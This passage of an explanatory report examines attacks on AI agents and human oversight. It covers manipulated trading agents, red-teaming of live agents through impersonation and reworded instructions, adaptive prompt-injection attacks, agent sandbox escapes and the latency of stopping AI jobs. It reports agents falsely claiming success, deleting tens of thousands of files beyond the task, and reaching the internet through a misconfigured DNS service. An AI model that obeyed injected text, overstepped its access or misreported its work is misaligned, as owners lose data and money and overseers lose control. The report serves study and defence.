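An opponent can also tamper with the agent's memory or influence it through other agents. A false record can affect decisions long after the opponent has gone, and an agent that trusts its peers may pass a planted instruction on to them. Opponents often combine these methods. For instance, a forged headline is most useful to an opponent who knows that the agent always sells on bad news.

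### Small corruptions in a trading agent

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of such attacks on trading agents. It divides an agent into four components: market intelligence (prices and news), strategy formulation (the prompts and reasoning), portfolio and ledger handling (the record of what the agent owns), and trade execution. It reports attacks on the first three.

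Every run replayed the same October prices for about 100 large US companies, and each agent started with $5,000. Each attacked run added one attack to the clean run and changed nothing else. An "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and steps, while a "procedural" agent went through fixed stages of analysis, decision and order. The last column of the table shows the largest share of its portfolio that the agent held in one stock.

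| Target of the attack | Agent | Return, clean → attacked | Largest fall from a peak | Largest holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Adaptive | 11.6% → 5.3% | 4.7% → 4.9% | 80% → 77% |
| Prompt | Adaptive | 7.8% → 0.9% | 2.3% → 8.1% | 39% → 100% |
| Prompt | Procedural | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.6% → 1.8% | 19% → 16% |
| Stored trade records | Adaptive | 7.8% → 1.9% | 2.3% → 3.4% | 39% → 43% |
| Stored trade records | Procedural | 1.0% → −0.2% | 1.5% → 1.7% | 16% → 15% |
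| Reported holdings | Adaptive | 7.8% → 9.8% | 2.3% → 3.1% | 39% → 63% |
| Reported holdings | Procedural | 0.9% → −61.0% | 1.6% → 92.0% | 19% → 100% |

The attack on reported holdings did by far the most damage, although it changed only one kind of number. Whenever the procedural agent checked its account, the software reported that the agent held the same amount of a certain stock. The agent sold some, saw the same amount at the next check, and sold again. Each sale was sensible given what the agent saw, but once it had sold all it owned, it was selling borrowed shares, a bet that the price would fall. The bet grew with every cycle, and the agent's average position was 647% of its capital instead of the usual 21%. Prices rose, and the agent's $5,000 fell to about $1,929.

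The same attack made money for the adaptive agent. The software falsely showed that the agent held none of a certain stock, so the agent kept buying more, and the price happened to rise. An owner who judged the agent by its returns would have been pleased, even though an attacker was controlling the size of its position.

In another test, Yan and colleagues replaced the agent's price feed with a false one that showed Microsoft and Apple shares falling by about 60% in a day. The agent spent 78% of its cash on them. The next day, the false prices rebounded and the agent sold everything. On the third day, it wrongly treated the Apple shares as still in its portfolio and did nothing. The agent made this last mistake on its own, since the attack had changed prices and news but not the record of its trades.

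The 61% loss is convincing even as a single result because it has a clear mechanism. The smaller differences are less convincing, because the tables give only one result per condition, from one month of rising prices, and a gap of a percentage point or two could be chance. Trading was also free, which makes the results of the adaptive agent whose prompt was attacked look better than they should, since it made 391 trades instead of 47. That attack rewrote the agent's main instructions directly, and an outsider who can only plant text on a web page has much less power.

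Yan and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that procedural agents resist fake news better, because it includes no clean run in which the procedural agent received news. The agent earned 5.8% with fake news, more than in either of its clean runs.

### When many agents share a habit

Yan and colleagues measured only the harm to the agent's owner. If many agents trade the same stock, an attack on them can also move the price for everyone else. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied this possibility after reviewing 15 academic designs for trading agents.

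None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, and the most widely used design takes more than four minutes per decision. No design both records the source of a news item and requires a second source to confirm it. Seven of the designs have released code, and none of it enforces a position limit or a stop-loss outside the model. (A stop-loss sells a holding once its price falls to a set level.) These ratings cover research prototypes, and none of the released code can send an order to a broker. A company that connects a prototype to a real account may add its own limits, so the ratings don't show how exposed commercial agents are.

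Wang and Saxena then asked three recent models what they would do with 300 shares after an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in every case and GPT-5.6 Luna in 77% of cases, nearly always selling all the shares. All three also sold everything after reading a version of the fake press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes in 2000.

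The models did better on some famous hoaxes, partly because they had memorised them. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions had injured Barack Obama. When Gemini was given the original message, it sold in 28% of cases and often identified the hoax. When Wang and Saxena replaced Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96%. A test that reuses old attacks can therefore greatly overstate how well a model would resist new ones.

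Hundreds of agents then traded in a simulated market the way the three models had. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the fake headline caused a crash of at least 5% in 2% of runs. With 200 agents, it did so in 92%. With 300 or more, every run crashed, whichever of the three models was used. This happened largely because the agents sold at nearly the same time. A single seller who spread 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. When 400 agents holding the same total number of shares all sold within one four-minute decision cycle, the price fell by about 9.6%.

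A rule that froze new orders after a sudden fall, without consulting the model, reduced this to 1.1%. Requiring a second source stopped the agents from reacting to the headline but did nothing when the trouble began with a real fall in price. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 headline runs, because it compares the price with a five-minute average, which was also falling. Automatic stop-loss sales made things much worse, since each sale pushed other agents past their own limits.

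The number of agents needed for a crash depends on the simulated market, which was about as thin as the market for a rarely traded stock. Every agent in a run also used the same model and held the same number of shares. Real investors are more varied, so the simulation is more useful for explaining how a shared habit can cause a crash than for predicting when one will happen.

Unlike in most attacks on agents, the executed order settles too quickly for a person to review it first, and the attacker can profit from the market by betting on a price fall before publishing the false report. The losses may also look like ordinary bad luck, which delays discovery. Mao and colleagues' survey of commerce between agents covers related risks in payments and negotiation, but mostly in commerce protocols rather than individual trading systems.

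### Two weeks with live agents

Backtests and simulated markets leave out the opponent who talks to the agent and changes tactics after each refusal. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents in this way. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports 16 case studies from the exercise and classifies 11 as failures. The agents ran around the clock on their own virtual machines, with email, the chat service Discord, persistent memory and the ability to run any command. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

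Many of the successful attacks involved no technical skill. One agent refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email, but then sent the whole email, including the number. Another gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who wasn't its owner after he claimed to be in a hurry. An agent agreed to delete a secret email but had no tool for doing so, so it wiped its own mail program and reported success, even though the email was still in the mailbox.

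Opponents have exploited agents' memory and context. In one case, a researcher changed his display name to that of the agent's owner. The agent noticed because the underlying account number had not changed, and it refused to obey him. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of this exchange. There, the agent accepted the false name, deleted its memory files and gave him administrator rights.

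In the other case, a researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a "constitution", a set of rules in an online document that he could edit at any time. He later added instructions to it. The agent refused about half of them at first, but he reworded each refused instruction, sometimes using the agent's own objections, until it complied. The agent removed people from the chat server and, without being asked, sent the document to another agent.

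The agents resisted other attacks. One refused to spread disguised malicious instructions to other agents and rejected more than 14 variations of a related trick. Another wouldn't forge the sender of an email, however harmless the researcher made it sound. A third refused to alter stored emails directly, although it had the access. One agent warned another that a researcher was making the same suspicious request to both of them. The second agent promised to be more careful, but Shapira and colleagues found no trace of the new policy in its memory files.

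Some of these successes were fragile. A researcher claimed by email to be the real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Two agents correctly dismissed the claim, but they checked it by asking that account, which an impostor would have controlled.

Shapira and colleagues had no control group and didn't aim to estimate failure rates. Their case studies prove that these failures can happen, but can't show how often, or whether one model is safer than the other, because the agents had different owners and received different attacks. The researchers also didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. They ignored the software makers' advice not to let untrusted people talk to the agents, so a carefully configured agent should do better. The failed defences are more informative than the successful ones, because several researchers failed to impersonate an owner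 before one found the version that worked.

### Defences against an attacker who responds

Developers have built many defences against prompt injection and often test them on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) retested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. Some protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its rules. The automated attackers proposed candidate texts, scored the results, kept the best and tried again. More than 500 people also took part in a public competition.

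Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences. For two defences that use special prompts to keep the model on its task, the rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injected instructions, it rose from 2% to 96%. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in every case. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing budgets and sometimes full knowledge of the defence, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary criminal would achieve.

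A defence scores better against a weaker attacker, which can mislead a buyer who sees only that score. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that adapts its attacks without running a large search. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, blocked all of the benchmark's fixed attacks with the model GPT-4o mini. *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attacks got through PIGuard 28% of the time, and those of Nasr and colleagues got through 71% of the time, though the two tests differed in more than the attacker.

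Models have since become much harder to fool, and attackers have become more capable. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured both trends in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 attacking agents shared notes and tried to make a model call a tool unrelated to its task. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model resisted the first 150 attempts.

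| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% |

An evaluator who used only the weaker attackers would have found no successful attack on Gemini 4 Argon. When the attacker was also Argon and had up to 320 attempts, Argon resisted in only 66% of scenarios. If every attempt were equally likely to work, the result for the first 150 would predict about 74%. The lower figure is consistent with attackers improving as they go, but 100 scenarios are too few to be sure.

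Learning from one scenario to the next helped even more. Argon's attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in 35% of scenarios when Argon started with no stored strategies and couldn't add any. When Argon could save what had worked and reuse it, they failed in only 5%.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a deployed Gemini agent. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the model, and the planted actions were harmless, so the model was less likely to refuse them than obviously malicious ones. Real attackers also may not get 150 tries at the same situation unless they can practise on a copy.

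One response is to train the defending model against an attacker that also keeps learning. In *GPT-Red* (2026), the two models improved by playing against each other, and the defender's resistance to attacks held back from training rose almost steadily. Tseng and colleagues tried similar repeated training in Go, and the program looked strong until they trained a new adversary against it. Resistance to a fixed set of held-back attacks is therefore weaker evidence than resistance to a newly trained attacker would be.

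Another approach is to restrict what the agent can do even if an injection succeeds. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke worked this way. *AutoDojo* includes some that do, and several of them still gave protection against its adaptive attacks. One such system, Progent, checks each tool call against a written policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent's developers measured attack success of about 0.5% to 4.2% with attacks adapted to it. However, they were testing their own system, and an attacker could target the language model that writes the policy. The attacks in *AutoDojo* also succeeded considerably more often when the user's request was vague, probably because it was then harder to tell whether an unexpected action was part of the task.

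## Can people intervene in time?

People are often the last defence when an agent makes a mistake or follows an opponent's instructions, but they can only prevent damage that hasn't happened yet. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared from Reddit, but TechRadar covered it in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

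InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) relays more of the developer's account. The agent's instructions were to copy certain files, correct the copies and test them without touching the originals. Ten such tasks went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test folder that contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that only point to another place on the disk. While cleaning up, the agent followed the junctions to the real files. It deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which the developer had wanted gone. It also destroyed the stored contents that git needed for recovery, so git could list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files. The agent reported the mistake only afterwards.

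These figures come from the developer alone, but the mechanism is plausible. According to Developpez.com's *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé…*, the agent had written a cleanup script that didn't recognize the links. A script runs without the model, so it can delete about 468 files per second, far faster than a model could request the deletions one by one.

### Four ways to oversee an agent

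To intervene, a person must detect that something is happening, understand what it is, decide what to do, and make that decision take effect. The common forms of oversight differ in what the agent does during these four steps.

**Approving each action.** An approval gate makes the agent wait for permission before it acts. Detection takes almost no time because the software presents the request, and a refusal takes effect at once because nothing has happened yet. Nearly all the delay comes from the person understanding the request and deciding. The agent can't do harm while it waits, however long the person takes, but a price can move or ransomware can spread. How well approval works also depends on what the person can see in the request. Approval would have saved the 48,218 files only if the developer had noticed that a script for tidying a test folder mishandled junctions.

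**Watching with the power to veto.** The agent goes ahead unless someone objects, so all four steps have to fit into the time before the action takes effect. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which was too short for them, whereas Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions leaves plenty of time.

**Reviewing afterwards** lets the agent act without waiting. Detection may take days, and people then repair the damage instead of preventing it. This works well for actions that someone can reverse or compensate for, but after an irreversible action, it can only prevent a repetition. However, a reviewer can see the whole run. OpenAI argues that checking single actions no longer reveals what a model is trying to do in runs that last hours, days or weeks. In one of its examples, a model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so that it could upload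 its work to the code-sharing site GitHub. Many of the steps in such a search could pass for ordinary troubleshooting.

**Stopping the system.** Someone halts the agent, usually after a monitor raises an alarm. This requires the least knowledge of what the agent should have done, but the damage continues until all four steps are complete.

### How long does a stop take?

The best-documented example is Control Room, which lets OpenAI stop any job that runs its models for research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, includes it among the company's safeguards for models in development. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model's output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also stops if Control Room itself goes down. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the servers running the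 model stop the output, so a researcher's own program doesn't need to include a way to stop. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay, which occurs because the servers keep a temporary copy of each job's permission to run.

But the 35 seconds cover only the last of the four steps. An incident on 20 September 2026, also described by 日本時事新聞, shows how long the others can take. An agent in training found a route to the internet through a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Stopping the job took 2.5 hours. If the halt took 35 seconds, it accounted for about 0.4% of that time.

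OpenAI had already set targets for the earlier steps in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) aims for an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system picking up a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule is sensible because staff who are still uncertain pause the agent instead of letting it run while they investigate further. In September, detection was quicker than the target, but stopping the job took five times as long as the rule would have allowed, if the alert was serious enough for the rule to apply.

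The following table compares these delays with the recorded speeds of the file deletion and of the burst of mistaken orders in the cryptocurrency event, where agents issued 4,938 sell orders in three hours. The comparison assumes that both continued at a steady rate.

| Delay | Files deleted by then | Sell orders issued by then |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds (OpenAI's halt, once someone has decided) | 16,385 (34%) | 16 |
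| 18 minutes (first human check in September, at the latest) | all 48,218 | 494 |
| 1 hour (OpenAI's two August targets combined) | all 48,218 | 1,646 |
| 2.5 hours (from the September check to the stop) | all 48,218 | 4,115 |

A response within an hour would have prevented two thirds of the sell orders but none of the deletions. Each trading agent made a decision every four or five minutes, so a halt that took effect within 35 seconds would usually have stopped it before its next one. Whether people can intervene in time therefore depends less on how clever the agent is than on what its tools can do between decisions.

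Halting the model may not stop the damage. If the agent has already started a deletion script, the script can keep running without further output from the model, so someone would also have to stop the script or cut off its access to the files.

Stopping an agent is harder for an outsider. If a company could not or would not halt a dangerous system, a government might try to cut the power. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly and lawfully. They would first have to find the computers running the agent, and the realistic route would be a court order. Backup power could also keep the agent running, as it did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, adds that proposals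 for an AI "kill switch" leave unclear who may use it, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. These problems lengthen the decision step, and better engineering cannot shorten it.

AI may help people understand a failure faster. OpenAI's *How Ultrafast cut incident investigation from hours to minutes at OpenAI* (2026) describes engineers using a fast version of the company's coding agent to investigate several possible causes of a failure at once. The article advertises OpenAI's own product, so the amount of time saved is uncertain. Using AI in this way also means that the person deciding whether to trust one AI system relies on the output of another.

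### How often is a person involved?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise agents in ordinary use. In one part of the study, researchers had Claude assess a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that agents made through Anthropic's API. Claude read each call in context and judged its risk, whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible. About 80% of the calls seemed to come from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73%, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

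The 73% is an upper bound. When the researchers checked Claude's judgments, it was nearly always right when it said a call had no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Being "in the loop in some way" is also a much looser standard than approving the call. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them.

Anthropic also couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, and it had data only on its own models, from late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Long coding jobs count for more in the sample than short tasks because they make more calls, so the figures describe agents' overall activity better than they describe the typical agent.

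The 0.8% is compatible with Waghmare and Sufi's registry, which rates 21% of tools as irreversible, because agents may use those tools less often than others. For example, an agent may read a hundred files for every email it sends. The two figures are also based on different definitions.

Although 0.8% is a small share, it amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. If a hypothetical service handled 100 million calls a day, 800,000 would be irreversible. At one minute each, a reviewer could check 480 in an eight-hour shift, so the service would need almost 1,700 reviewers. But a hypothetical company whose agents made 10,000 calls a day would have only 80 irreversible ones, which one person could review in 80 minutes. The share also doesn't measure risk, because an email with a typo and the deletion of a customer database each count as one action.

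People were involved less often in more complex tasks. Claude identified human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is less practical when a task has more steps, but mistakes in such tasks are also harder to spot later.

The other part of the study followed users of Claude Code. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have replaced approval with monitoring.

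That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of how many mistakes users catch. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start, and they may attempt harder tasks. The study didn't count the errors users missed, so it can't show that monitoring is as safe as approval.

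People also have little time to monitor most turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so someone who looked away for a minute would usually find the turn finished. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes at the January peak.

### The quality of human judgment

A person who has enough time to intervene may still make the wrong decision. One possible reason is approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so a permission request every two minutes would mean 600 requests a week. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may be fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users approve carelessly, but when approving is almost always right, it can become a habit.

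In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2018) recorded brain activity and eye movements over a working week and found that people paid less attention to security warnings the more often they saw them. Attention partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people also heeded permission warnings on their phones less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

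Rare problems are harder to spot, even for someone trying to find them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. If reviewers of agents behaved similarly and 1% of requests were harmful, they would approve three of the ten harmful requests in every 1,000. The exact rate may not carry over, because reading a command is a different task from searching an image. But harmful requests are probably much rarer than one in 100, which would make the problem worse.

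Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, over other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it 65% of the time, although the gauges were correct. A human check on a reliable system can therefore add much less protection than an independent check would.

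People also lose situational awareness, their understanding of what is going on, when they watch a task instead of doing it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make decisions with varying amounts of computer help, then took that help away. Those who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. This is a serious weakness of any plan for a person to take over from an agent in an emergency, because that person has probably done the least work on the problem.

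Militaries have faced these problems in air defence for decades. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy fighter. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, found in 2005 that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. The crews had the authority to refuse to fire, but they had little time to decide and little independent information to check the system's classification.

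However, people also make mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. Stress and expectation can distort people's judgment, so giving them the final decision does not guarantee a better outcome.

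**Supervising AI agents.** Recent experiments suggest that language models create similar problems. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised agents on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agents wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The agents did well when the plan was good and the user stepped in where necessary, but users easily trusted bad plans too much when they looked plausible. This is a problem for approval gates, since language models are very good at writing plausible plans.

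*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people understand work that AI helped them do. Fifty-two software developers used an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap in questions about finding errors. The assistant helped only on request, so an agent that does the whole job might leave its user knowing even less. The experiment used ordinary tasks with no opponent and no real losses. How well people supervise agents during an attack or a market crash is still largely untested.

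### What do the rules require?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, they must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. But it sets no general response time, and it doesn't require a person to approve every action. (A stricter rule for remote biometric identification normally requires two people to verify a match separately.)

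These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring. An amendment in force by the end of July moved this date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

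Even then, Article 14 will cover few of the agents discussed here. Annex III doesn't list trading, the Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, and its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from one of the main high-risk categories.

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and US officials have said the level can differ between weapons and situations. A commander may exercise judgment by choosing where, when and against what to use a weapon, without approving each shot.

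The directive also requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further input. This is closer to a limit set in advance than to an approval gate. But the directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, and a model that only advises officials in a crisis isn't a weapon. So neither rule settles how much human control an agent defending a network should have.

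### Approve every irreversible act, or supervise by exception?

One view is that a person should approve every irreversible action. The main argument is that nobody can correct a mistake later, so a check is useful only before the action. Liu and colleagues' tests showed that the agents' own restraint is too weak to replace this check. Approval also makes a particular person responsible for the decision, which matters most when the action could kill someone.

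This need not overwhelm the reviewers if the gate covers only irreversible actions. At the company with 10,000 tool calls a day, spending ten seconds on every call would take almost 28 hours, but spending two minutes on each of the 80 irreversible ones would take two hours and 40 minutes. Fewer requests should also reduce approval fatigue. However, someone has to recognize which actions are irreversible. A rule that paused for "delete the live project" might well have let through "clean up the test folder", which is how Claude Code lost the 48,218 files.

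The alternative is supervision by exception, in which the agent acts alone and a person steps in when a monitor or the agent signals a problem. Anthropic argues for leaving this option open because requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It says rules should focus on whether people can intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from such rules, but the research on habituation supports its point about routine approvals. Supervision by exception also lets people judge a whole run, and it is the only one of the two options that can work when an attack takes seconds.

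Oversight by exception depends on the exception reaching someone in time. An opponent will try not to trigger the monitor, and the person who answers the alarm starts out knowing little about the situation. OpenAI's September incident took 2.5 hours to stop after a person had begun looking into it, even though the company had an unusually strong reason to be careful. That delay is acceptable for a harmless question to a chatbot, but not for a transfer of money.

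The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic objects to requiring approval for every action, not specifically for irreversible ones. The remaining disagreement is about irreversible actions that can't wait. For an ordinary payment or deletion, waiting a few minutes for approval usually does less harm than the mistake it might prevent, so approval is the better choice. In a missile attack or a fast-moving intrusion, a person who insists on approving each response may lose what they were trying to protect. They can still keep control by deciding beforehand what the agent may do alone, for example that it may disconnect a server but not wipe it, though this control depends on how well those limits are enforced when the person isn't there.

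## Which limits hold when nobody approves each action?

A limit set in advance is useful only if it still holds when the agent is wrong. A limit written in the prompt often fails to hold, because the model can misread it or give it too little weight. A limit enforced by ordinary code can hold, but only for the quantities the code measures.

DX Terminal Pro, the cryptocurrency event that Barton and colleagues ran in 2026, used both kinds of limit, and its records are detailed enough to compare them. In 21 days, its 3,505 agents called the model 7.5 million times and carried out about 300,000 blockchain actions. They traded about $20 million, using more than 5,000 ETH (Ethereum's currency) that belonged to their users.

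### One trade from instruction to settlement

Suppose a user deposits one ETH, prohibits any single trade above 20% of the available ETH, and writes the instruction "sell half of any token that falls by 30%". The ETH goes into a vault, a program on the blockchain that holds it for that user's agent. The settings and the instruction also go onto the blockchain, creating a public record of what the user wanted at any moment.

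About every five minutes, the software reads the latest settings and writes a new prompt from fixed rules, current prices, the vault's contents, the user's instruction and the agent's recent decisions. The model, a version of Qwen3, must answer with exactly one tool call: buy, sell or observe.

An order from the model to spend half the ETH on one token exceeds the 20% cap, so the software rejects it before it reaches the blockchain. The software also checks that the token is one of the 12 in the event, that the vault has enough funds, and that the trade stays within the user's limit on slippage, the gap between the expected price and the actual one. An order that passes these checks goes to the blockchain for settlement. A log links every stage, so someone can later trace a bad trade to the user's instruction, the prompt or the model.

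The account that submitted the trades had only the access it needed for that job, following the principle of least privilege. It could exchange one token for another, but it couldn't withdraw money, change the user's settings or call other programs on the blockchain. An attacker who deceived a DX Terminal Pro agent might have made it trade badly, and perhaps profited by taking the other side of its trades, but couldn't have made it send them the money. At PocketOS, by contrast, the access token that the agent found could delete a whole storage volume.

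The cap on trade size applies to each trade separately, so an agent can still spend much of its ETH quickly. Under a 20% cap, an agent that bought something at every opportunity would spend 59% of its ETH in four trades, or about 20 minutes. Even under the lowest cap a user could set, 5%, it would spend half in about an hour. Agents were instructed in the prompt to wait 20 minutes before buying more of the same token, but this was only an instruction, and it didn't cover buying a different token.

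### When a ceiling becomes a target

Barton and colleagues revised the prompt 24 times in the three weeks before launch. The failures they found show that written limits can be unreliable.

In early tests, 57% of the agents' decisions to sell cited rules that didn't exist, such as "Rule A" and "Hierarchy rule #2". The share fell to 3% after the developers removed wording that sounded like law from the prompt, explained that earlier decisions were context and not precedent, and prohibited invented rules. But a better prompt only makes a mistake less likely. If half of the event's 300,000 actions were sales and the 3% rate carried over, about 4,500 sales would still have cited an invented rule.

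Numbers in the prompt caused a different problem. One version let agents "allocate up to 33%" to a token, and the model treated the maximum as a target. Some agents then tried to restore equal shares at every turn. Another version told agents to only observe on a minimum share of turns, which varied by activity setting. Agents on the highest of the five settings then traded less often (8.3% of turns) than those on the middle setting (10.7%). The developers fixed this by replacing the numbers with comparisons. If the code had enforced the 33% maximum, the model could still have aimed for 33% but couldn't have exceeded it.

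Moving the fee warning to the start of the prompt drew the model's attention to it, but agents that read about the fee before any market data also tended to stop trading. Fees were the main reason for 32.5% of their decisions to observe instead of trading. That share fell below 10% after the developers put the fee next to the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10–50%. Position also affected how agents followed users' own instructions. When a high-priority instruction came after the general advice on pacing, that advice still accounted for 68.6% of the decisions not to trade.

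Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the reasoning records into these categories, and a model's stated reasons aren't always the cause of its decision. The reversed activity setting is stronger evidence because it rests on a count of trades.

### Settled trades and good trades

The developers froze the prompt and the checks for the whole event. The 99.9% settlement rate leaves out orders that failed the checks, so it could have been just as high even if the model had proposed thousands of invalid trades.

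Users' profits are more direct evidence of whether the trades were good. Among active users, the most successful group was the 87 who set the sliders and wrote strategies but never used the chat, and only 41% of them made a profit after fees. Users who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform. But users chose their own instructions, so those who wrote precise ones may have known more about trading.

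Limits on each vault also couldn't prevent many agents from making the same trade at about the same time, because every one of those trades could have been within its owner's limits. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 occasions on which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. In the largest, there were 438 sales, a median of 9.5 seconds apart.

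Barton and colleagues built the system, ran the event and judged the results. Their account of why it worked therefore deserves more caution than their trade counts, which anyone can check on the public blockchain. They also didn't run a live group without hard limits, so nobody knows how much money those limits saved.

### A short list of permitted actions

An obvious limit for a trading agent is a maximum amount of money. A limit is harder to find for an agent that defends a network, because blocking a connection can be harmless or disastrous depending on the connection. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested a design in which the model never acts on the network itself. The model investigates and submits a report requesting an action, and ordinary code decides whether to carry out the request.

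Each agent consists of three files. The manifest lists the actions the agent may request, the fields its report must contain and the number of searches it may make. The prompt contains instructions for investigating. The context file describes the local network, including which services normally send data out. After an alert, the model searches the logs and writes a report, which includes a field for whether it has confirmed an attack. The code checks that the report is complete and that the manifest includes the requested action. In the tests, the only permitted action was to block traffic to one port at one network address.

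The attack imitated DarkSide, the ransomware used against the US company Colonial Pipeline. In 13 of 18 trials, the agent blocked the attacker between 26 and 76 seconds after the first prompt. In those trials, the attack never got beyond the first machine, and no files left the network. In the other five trials, the attacker took over seven machines and stole four files.

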